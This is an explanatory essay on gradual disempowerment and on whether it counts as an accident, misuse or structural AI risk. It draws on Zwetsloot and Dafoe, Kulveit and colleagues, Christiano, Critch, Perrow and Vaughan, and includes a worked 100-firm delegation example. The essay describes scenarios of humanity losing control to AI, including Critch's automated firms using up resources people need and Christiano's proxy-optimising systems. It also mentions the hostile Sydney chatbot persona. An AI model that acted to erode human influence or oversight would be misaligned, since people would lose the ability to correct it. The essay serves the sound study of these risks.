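# Gradual disempowerment and the accident, misuse and structure scheme for AI risks

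## The three-way scheme: accident, misuse and structure

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Gradual disempowerment is the slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. The idea is newer than the three-way scheme and could belong under one of its headings, several or none.

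How a risk is classified matters in practice because each category suggests different remedies to a government, such as deterring people for misuse and repairing faults for accidents. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrasted their scenario with deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons, and with an abrupt bid for power by AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They thought these two scenarios took up most of the discussion.

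Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the third heading, structure, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article published on the website Lawfare in February 2019. They called the division into misuse and accident the prevailing approach in the field and argued that it missed a great deal. They wanted analysts to keep this division and add what they called a structural perspective. The meaning of that phrase depends on what they took misuse and accident to cover.

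### Misuse and accident

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse risk as the risk of harm from people using AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as their examples of deepfakes (realistic but synthetic video, audio or photographs) made for political disruption and drones that could act as mobile roadside bombs. But the definition could also cover an employer who used AI callously without wishing to hurt anyone, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not say where unethical use begins. People who worry about misuse tend to stress that the same capability can serve good and bad ends, and they look for ways to keep it from people who would misuse it, such as reviewing AI research before publication.

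Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. The remedies are technical. Engineers try to make systems interpretable, so that people have some insight into how they work, and robust, so that they do not fail catastrophically when circumstances change. Harm from a system that does exactly what its makers wanted is not an accident in this sense, however severe the harm.

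Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who think in terms of accidents or misuse tend to consider only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policymakers then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. If the chain is much longer, they will miss chances to intervene earlier.

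Their first illustration is the European railways, which on one prominent reading helped to cause the First World War. Armies mobilised by train on interlocking schedules, so a government had to decide quickly and mobilise either fully or not at all. That left little room for caution in a crisis where, many argue, most of the governments were acting defensively and under uncertainty. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them.

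Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The war plans are also in dispute, especially those of Germany and Britain, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. So the example is poor evidence that technology has caused a war in this way, but it does describe a mechanism that neither "accident" nor "misuse" covers.

### One agent, or the slope

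Social scientists distinguish structure, the surroundings and incentives in which people act, from agency, what particular people choose to do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrast their structural perspective with the older misuse and accident perspectives by considering what a policymaker would try to change under each. A policymaker concerned with misuse would try to change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access. One concerned with accidents would try to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Both focus on a single agent who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently.

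One way to distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse is the single-agent counterfactual, which asks whether the harm would have been prevented if one person or system had behaved differently. The categories of misuse and accident fit cases where the answer is yes. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the answer is no, because the level of risk would stay about the same whatever any one agent did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, explains that many different people might set off the avalanche, so preventing it by watching individuals would mean stopping every one of them.

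In the avalanche comparison, a particular skier did start the avalanche, and without that skier it would not have happened when it did. But the chance of an avalanche stays the same, since the next skier would probably trigger one too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe state their assumption about the level of risk, and asking about the single event instead can give a different answer in the same case.

An analyst who takes the structural perspective asks how incentives and surroundings shape what actors do, and how AI changes those surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest some starting questions. Does a technology make it harder to tell an aggressor from a defender? Does it create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance? Does it make a competition look more like winner-take-all? An analyst can ask these questions about any risk, including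 those already classed as accident or misuse.

### AI's effect on structure

The influence runs in two directions. In one, AI changes political, social or economic conditions in ways that pressure even competent, well-meaning decision-makers to do costly or risky things.

Nuclear deterrence was the best-developed case in 2019. It depends on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could hit back. As long as each side has them, neither gains by striking first. Some analysts feared that AI, together with other new technologies, could undermine deterrence by collecting and processing data so well that one state could track, and perhaps destroy, another's missiles, submarines and command systems. A state that doubted its forces would survive would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

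The war that followed might involve no AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe maintain that AI would still have raised the risk of nuclear war, because it had changed the situation in which leaders were choosing. They say it "remains to be seen" how plausible this scenario is. They see a similar pattern in cyber operations. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis comes, and to escalate quickly once it does.

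Zwetsloot and Dafoe also briefly name three harms outside the security field. AI could lead to monopolistic markets if it brings increasing returns to scale, which give large companies an advantage from their size. It could displace labour if it makes machines an increasingly attractive substitute for workers. It could also erode privacy if it makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and profit from. Researchers had raised all three harms before, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe identified the mechanisms behind them as structural.

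Labour displacement is the example that bears most directly on gradual disempowerment, since Kulveit and colleagues rest much of their economic argument on it. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed it as one of several possible social harms and did not suggest that it might end in a permanent loss of human influence. As in the nuclear case, society could suffer the harm without an accident or any obvious misuse. They add in brackets that outcomes such as crisis escalation or the erosion of privacy could also be malicious. Privacy can disappear because a government sets out to destroy it or through millions of ordinary commercial decisions, so the kind of harm alone does not show how it came about.

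### Structure's effect on AI

In the other direction, existing incentives shape how people build and use AI, and so help cause harms that at first look like mere accidents or misuse. For example, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They say the engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but market and career pressures had also raised the risk.

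Nine months after the article appeared, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished investigating the crash. The findings in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), partly support the people who blamed the car's perception. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

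Uber's software also held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, and would not brake hard at all if a collision had become unavoidable. Uber told investigators that it used the delay because of false alarms. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted an automatic emergency brake, but it shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo brake could stay on, which suggests that the technical obstacle was real but could be overcome.

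The evidence about motive is also mixed. The phrase "dangerous trade-offs with safety", which Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, matches the wording of a Business Insider investigation, whose reporters spoke to seven current and former employees and read internal documents. In November 2017 a product manager's document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They gave safety as the reason, saying that abrupt moves could endanger other drivers. Employees described strong pressure from above to show a smooth ride, and the timing is consistent with that pressure having influenced the decision, but the documents do not show that it was the deciding factor.

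The investigators' broader conclusion was close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. The NTSB said the probable cause was that the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, failed to watch the road because her phone was distracting her. It also cited poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of protection against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works), and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

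Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez, the backup driver and the last link in the causal chain, pleaded guilty to endangerment four years later and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

For this one death, the answer to the single-agent counterfactual is yes, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. But the investigators also called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The risk would have remained with someone else in that seat night after night. The crash was an accident with structural causes, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to show that their perspective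 helps explain accidents too.

Competition between states makes the same problem harder. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for everyone at once through regulation and liability, but no comparable authority stands above countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. Work thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and the speed of their weapons put it at a disadvantage. If its adversaries reason the same way, caution on one side does not remove the pressure on either to adopt these weapons.

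For such cases Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour together. They cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a sign that countries sometimes manage this. They also wanted the engineers and ethicists then working on AI policy to be joined by historians and social scientists, who have long studied how climate change, segregation and war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them.

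### How the third heading travelled

The article mostly presents structure as a perspective, though it also uses the phrase "structural risks" near the end. Dafoe's slides from the same year, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), list eight "structural sources of risk" alongside accidents and misuse, including diffuse harms, irreversible achievements, unclear responsibility and competitive incentives. The same eight items appear earlier in the slides as reasons why AI will be hard to govern, so the items describe conditions that lead to harm more than a class of harms.

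Other writers have since treated structure as a separate heading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys several classifications, including one that has four areas, namely misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) extended the 2019 point that a race can push competitors to cut corners on safety. He applied it to anything of value that a competitor can give up for an advantage, such as privacy and equality. If nobody governs that competition, he wrote, it could in the long run pull humanity's future towards whatever competes best, whether or not that is good for people.

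## How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

Dafoe feared a future shaped by whatever competes best. Such a future would be bad for people once they no longer compete well, and Kulveit and colleagues start from that possibility. They published their argument in January 2025 and presented a version of it, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. They argue from incentives and historical comparison, but they ran no experiments and do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

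The argument concerns societal systems, which are large arrangements such as an economy, a culture or a state that people both shape and depend on. It makes six claims:

1. Societal systems now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they need human labour and thought.
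3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, people lose much of their hold on these systems, which may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If several systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end unable to keep themselves alive.

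Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system, whether an AI system or a whole society, satisfies what people want. They do not claim that today's societies are just or satisfy everyone. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment arises because societal systems need people's labour, thought and cooperation, and so tend to serve them. For example, a government that depends on healthy taxpayers has a reason to build hospitals even when no election is near. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

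Societies' dependence on people has never guaranteed that those people were treated decently. Slaveholders relied on the labour of people they brutalised, and governments have committed genocide while still needing workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have produced abhorrent outcomes, but argue that people kept some influence because societies needed them to function, and that a society that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on how badly societies can treat people by making them less dependent on human labour.

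### Work and spending

In the United States, labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending makes up about 70%. (These add up to more than 100% because the first is a share of the nation's income and the second is a share of its spending.) Kulveit and colleagues use the figures to show that people both supply the economy's labour and buy much of its output. Customers can rely on finding coffee in a shop because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn a living, and the customers have money for coffee mainly because they do useful work themselves.

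Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's 60% share as remarkably stable for over a century, but it looks less stable on a measure that covers businesses instead of the whole economy. By that measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share at 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The decline shows that labour's share can fall a long way without a crisis that forces anyone to respond. It does not prove that AI is replacing workers, because most of those 26 years passed before businesses had today's AI.

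Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people across nearly all thinking work, including the new jobs that would once have absorbed displaced workers. Their economic argument depends heavily on this, because firms would still need and pay people if they stayed better or cheaper than AI at a large class of jobs.

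If AI replaces most labour, money will no longer go mainly to workers. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households will then lose the spending power that gives firms a reason to make what households want. AI may also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and steer consumers through product recommendations. People's deliberate pressure on firms also weakens, because a strike matters less when the employer can carry on without the strikers, and an industry that people refuse to work in on principle could use AI workers.

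### Ideas that spread without people

Kulveit and colleagues define culture as beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and treat it as something that evolves. Ideas and habits compete, and the ones that people copy survive. Some spread because they help people, such as recipes, craft skills or ways of settling disputes. Others spread because of people's weaknesses, but until now even a harmful ideology has needed people to hold it and pass it on. Communities that ruined themselves tended to lose out to others, and their ideas usually disappeared with them. This dependence on people gave culture its implicit alignment with human interests. People also guide culture explicitly, through teaching, criticism and content moderation.

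AI could write songs and essays, choose who sees them and increasingly serve as the audience too. An idea could then spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1, would then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small, but they see the case as an early sign of a cultural pattern that machines help to sustain.

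AI could also strengthen bad incentives that already exist. Online platforms earn money from content that people find hard to stop viewing, and they test variations to find what holds attention. AI would let them test far more variations, perhaps faster than people could learn to resist the results.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture is harder to judge than the economy, because it shapes what people want as well as responding to it. If AI-made culture changed what people wanted, they might be happy with it. Anyone who still thought they had lost something would need a standard other than their satisfaction.

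### States that could do without their citizens

Governments have relied on citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrative work. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Charles Tilly, argue that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Rulers who needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to open schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

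AI could replace all of these contributions. Taxes could come mainly from AI profits instead of people's wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer officers able to refuse orders, and might let a government stop a protest before it grew. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend which laws to pass, and to draft and interpret laws that few people could follow without its help.

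The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives off income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its people. Its rulers can distribute money to keep elites and the army loyal, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped to build them. But an oil state still needs many people to staff its ministries and put down riots, and a state with advanced AI might not.

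### Why people would delegate anyway

All these losses begin with delegation, which means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. Each delegation can have a good reason. A firm may find that AI makes faster and better decisions about stock or investment. The firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. It also avoids many of the rules that come with employing people, such as minimum wages and social security contributions.

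Automation can have effects before it happens, because students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they think AI will soon take over. Fewer people then learn the skill, which makes AI more necessary.

Governments have similar reasons to use AI, and some of their own. AI could run public services more cheaply, and if it stayed under control, it would not take bribes or build a rival power base as officials sometimes do. Military planners worry about falling behind other countries. In private life, people can turn to chatbots for patience and affection that many struggle to find elsewhere. Once enough conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it miss some of what others share.

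Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist delegating to AI to be displaced by those who do not. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and so lose customers and investors. As firms that have delegated take over its market share, AI makes more of the economy's decisions, even if no manager has changed their mind about delegating. A cautious country could lose power to its rivals in much the same way. Regulation is also difficult, because the more a limit on AI costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it.

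This pressure would be stronger in some fields than in others. Some customers will pay extra for human service, and a well-enforced law can restrict delegation by all competitors in a country at once. The argument holds only if delegation brings a real advantage in most of the areas that matter and the limits on it are weak or patchy.

### How a loss in one system reaches the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people expect to keep societal systems in check work just as well in the other direction. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but companies can also influence governments and public opinion. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to do this. Companies that gain from replacing people with AI could likewise spend some of the gains on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and grow richer.

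Trying to fix one system can also move the problem to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This protects people's spending, but it makes them depend on the government for money, when the government used to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state gains this economic hold over people just when it needs them less.

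In many countries pensioners already live largely on state payments and still influence elections, so people can depend on the state without being powerless. But those countries' economies depend on other people's work, and no country has yet tried supporting nearly everyone this way. The burden-shifting argument shows that people's economic security would depend much more on elections and courts, but it does not show that redistribution would fail.

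The same problem arises with culture. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content by regulating what AI may produce, but this would give officials more power over what citizens read and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help limit officials' power, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to whatever was shaping voters' opinions.

Institutions may also lose the ability to reverse course. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that an institution that bypasses human judgement to save time will gradually lose the people who could have challenged the AI's decisions. These feedbacks all worsen the loss of human influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out feedbacks that would slow it, such as organised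 resistance.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The outcome could be mild or severe. In the mild case, called relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off. The economy might grow quickly and people might live comfortably on investments or a basic income, while AI made most decisions and most economic activity had little to do with what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose art is in some ways flourishing with the help of modern tools even though their cultures are marginal within modern states.

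Absolute disempowerment means losing the power to meet even basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or supply chains that only people use might stop being maintained. Food and housing could become unaffordable even if some things, such as entertainment, stayed cheap and total output was higher than ever.

Relative disempowerment does not automatically lead to absolute disempowerment. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept 1% of it, they would still have ten times as much as the whole economy produces today. But they would keep that 1% only as long as others respected their claim to it, and they would have little means of defending it. Kulveit and colleagues regard even disempowerment that leaves people comfortable as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards goals it chose. They say that permanent,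 worldwide disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, since people need substantial resources to flourish.

A period of prosperity would not rule out either outcome. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first as AI spreads but collapse before automation is complete.

### Earlier versions of the idea

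Several parts of this argument are older. In the forum post *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure than goals they cannot. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints, and investors can grow richer on paper while losing real control over how their money is used. Christiano expected people to notice and correct such gaps for a while, until the system became too complex for them to follow. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

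Christiano was describing what might happen if researchers failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. In the comments below the post, he said he thought they would probably solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also said that the slow phase might look quite brief to an onlooker. Kulveit and colleagues claim more broadly that people could lose influence even while each AI system does what its operators ask.

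The researcher Andrew Critch developed the competitive side of this account in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same end no matter who carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and that person usually rejoins them.

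In Critch's main story, companies buy software that does most of a manager's job, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to make a legal case against them. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

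Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more, faster, remains. The stories are invented, so they cannot show that the pressure would be strong enough to cause this ending in reality, but they illustrate why stopping one company might make little difference. Critch and Stuart Russell later included a similar story in a classification of AI risks, and Kulveit and colleagues say it matches their own.

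### An invented example: one hundred firms

In a hypothetical industry, 100 equal firms each make 1,000 purchasing decisions a year. At first, people make all 100,000 decisions. Each firm that delegates its purchasing to AI moves 1,000 decisions, or 1% of the total, from people to machines.

Each firm starts with a yearly profit of $500,000. A firm that delegates to AI saves $200,000 a year because the AI finds better prices. Competition passes the savings on to customers, so each time a firm delegates, prices fall slightly and every firm in the industry takes in $2,000 less.

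| Firms that have delegated | Decisions people still make | Profit of a firm using AI | Profit of a firm using people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | – | $500,000 |
| 1 | 99,000 | $698,000 | $498,000 |
| 50 | 50,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| 95 | 5,000 | $510,000 | $310,000 |

Each firm stands to gain $198,000 a year by delegating, however many others have already done so, because it saves $200,000 and loses only $2,000 from the resulting fall in prices. The first firm delegates to get ahead, but by the fiftieth firm's turn, its profit has already dropped by about $100,000 and it is trying to catch up. Customers benefit throughout, paying $19 million a year less once 95 firms have delegated. Each manager has acted sensibly, and none has decided that people should make only 5% of the industry's purchasing decisions.

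Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study a similar imbalance with a formal model of layoffs. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving, but the laid-off worker spends less, and all the firms in the market share that loss. With *N* equal firms, each bears only 1/*N* of the lost spending it causes. With their illustrative figures, AI does a $100 job for $30, which saves the firm $70. The worker replaces 30% of the lost wage with other income and spends half of any income in this market, so sales fall by $35. If there are 100 firms, the one that automated loses 35 cents of those sales.

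The firm therefore compares $70 with 35 cents, whereas all the firms together would compare $70 with $35. In the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop when the next one is no longer profitable. Acting separately, they automate about twice as much as would be best for their joint profits. They foresee this result perfectly, but automating that much is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. For the same reason, firms would have an incentive to break a voluntary agreement to automate less. The model covers jobs and profits in a single market and does not measure influence, but it shows that firms can foresee a shared loss and still cause it.

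In the purchasing example, the lost influence would become visible if people objected to a supplier, say for polluting a river. Suppose the supplier sells equally to all 100 firms. At the start, it would lose 40% of its sales if human buyers at 40 firms refused to deal with it. After 95 firms have delegated purchasing, the human buyers at the other five could reduce its sales by at most 5%.

The owners of the other firms could tell their AI systems to avoid the supplier too. A firm that delegates purchasing can still set the rules, so decisions made by AI can still serve the owners' wishes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, but that fraction wouldn't show whose wishes the decisions serve. But if the polluting supplier is also the cheapest, a firm that avoids it pays more than its rivals do. Competition then discourages owners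 from giving this instruction, just as it discouraged them from keeping human buyers.

A firm acting alone would find it hard to go back. If one of the 95 returned to human buyers, it would lose $198,000 a year and restore only one percentage point. If all 95 went back together, each would lose only $10,000, but someone would have to organise it, and customers would pay an extra $19 million.

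## Whether the loss is an accident or misuse

The managers in the 100-firm example got the savings they wanted, and their purchasing software worked. But people in the industry lost most of their say over which suppliers prospered. Whether that loss counts as an accident depends on what kind of failure an accident requires, and on how much beyond the software counts as part of the "system" that fails.

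### When the software works

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents narrowly, as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a machine-learning system because its designers gave it the wrong objective, trained it carelessly or made some other mistake in building it. For example, if a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its way, because its reward does not depend on the vase.

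An AI system can follow its instructions and still cause an accident, as the robot did. In one large group of accidents that Amodei and colleagues describe, the system pursues its formal objective perfectly, but the objective is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even while every AI system follows its instructions, but that isn't enough to place gradual disempowerment outside this definition. The systems' specifications would also have to match what their designers wanted.

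*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers were watching for bias, but they used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers did not want this, and a better objective would have avoided it.

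The purchasing software, by contrast, does what the owner hoped. It finds good parts at lower prices, and people stop making 1,000 decisions a year. The designer of the robot will agree that it should have gone round the vase, but an owner who sees the lost decisions will probably leave the software on, because it also brings an extra $198,000 a year. Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe, in which machines improve the crime figures without making anyone safer, is closer to the health-care model. So parts of the scenario could be accidents in the narrow sense, but the central mechanism isn't one.

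Amodei and colleagues also describe accidents more loosely, as cases where a designer has a task in mind and the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". They add that avoiding side effects is really a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms that an activity imposes on outsiders. People's lost influence could be such a harm. But "unexpected" doesn't fit well with an outcome that researchers have already described in print. If an accident has to be unexpected, the loss would stop being an accident as the warnings spread, even if the loss itself hadn't changed.

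### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety science, the study of how accidents happen in complex systems, has a wider idea of an accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow applies it to systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning small failures can combine in ways the designers did not foresee. The second is tight coupling, meaning trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. "Normal" here means that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, even if such accidents are rare.

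An Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* describes the accident at Three Mile Island. A leak of perhaps a cup of water probably caused a false signal, which stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but workers had closed their valves during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators. Then a relief valve stuck open. Its light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close, so the operators thought the valve was shut, and a third of the coolant escaped over 140 minutes. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made things worse. They could have handled any of the failures separately. Perrow writes that "no one did anything seriously wrong" in the purest accidents of this type.

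Perrow's accidents still begin when something fails. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add that accidents can happen even when every part is working, if the parts interact unsafely. Kroll and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They argue that a model can pass its tests for fairness and reliability and still be part of an arrangement that hurts people. They use "AI system" to mean the whole arrangement, including the organisations, incentives and economic pressures around the model.

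This is the best support for the wide reading. If the "AI system" that behaves in unintended ways includes firms and the competition between them, then gradual disempowerment is an accident risk. Kroll and colleagues would probably dislike this use of their work, since they reject talk of risk from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from harm in real systems. But their point about working parts applies however advanced the parts are.

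Perrow's theory is harder to extend to gradual disempowerment. According to the Ohio review, a system in which everything happens slowly compared with human thought is not tightly coupled. Slowness normally gives people time to correct a mistake or find a substitute. Gradual disempowerment would be slow but hard to reverse, because the substitutes for AI are people, and fewer of them would still have the skills.

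Perrow also defines an accident as an unintended event that does damage and affects how the system functions. He leaves out ordinary pollution, and the reviewer thinks the definition also excludes the main harms of burning fossil fuels, because they are diffuse and happen by design. An economy that had stopped responding to people might likewise be working better than ever by its usual measures. An analyst could reply that the system is society as a whole, and that it is working badly if people can't influence it. But *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that an analyst can define a system so that a normal accident did or did not happen. If the answer depends on how the analyst defines the system, calling the loss an accident explains little about it.

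### Slipping standards without a crash

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower route to disaster in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account, engineers had seen erosion on earlier flights in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe.

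Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. An organisation departs from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new norm. The people involved sincerely believe they are being safe, unlike the "amoral calculator" of other theories, who knowingly breaks a rule because they expect to gain from it. Perrow, by contrast, attributed Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes and did not count it as a true system accident.

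Barkett and colleagues think the same drift is under way at leading AI companies. The companies compete to release models quickly, and they treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe. Safety researchers' findings may not reach or persuade the people who decide whether to release a model. The companies also largely design and run the tests that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019.

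Part of the comparison holds, because delegation could follow a similar course. The first firm to hand over its purchasing to software would probably check the orders closely. The tenth could point to nine others that had come to no harm. At the fiftieth, a manager who wanted to keep human buyers would have to justify the expense.

The comparison with Challenger is weaker when it comes to the outcome. The loss of the shuttle proved that the earlier confidence was misplaced. Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence of normalisation exists only after the failure it predicts, and that until then the same facts also fit an organisation that is learning. In relative disempowerment people would stay well off, so there might never be a failure to settle the question. There may also be no deviance, because no standard fixes how many of an industry's purchasing decisions people ought to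 make. Challenger's rockets had a designed temperature range, and launching in colder weather departed from it.

Safety science can partly address the lack of a final disaster. Safety engineers distinguish a loss, an outcome they want to avoid, from a hazard, a state that could lead to one. They define losses in advance, and a loss need not be sudden. A government could decide now to count it as a loss if an industry could no longer put people back in charge of its purchasing within a year. A shortage of trained buyers would then be a hazard, and inspectors could look for it while business was still going well.

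Barkett and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a disaster. They would examine successive versions of AI companies' safety policies. Changes that follow a competitor's advance would suggest normalisation, and changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning. Researchers could study firms' limits on AI purchasing in the same way.

So safety science can treat gradual disempowerment as an accident if someone has defined the loss beforehand. This makes "accident" a very broad category. Kroll and colleagues, for instance, include the 2008 financial crisis among their disasters. A government that classified the loss this way would still have to look beyond faulty machines for a remedy, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted their third heading, structure, to encourage.

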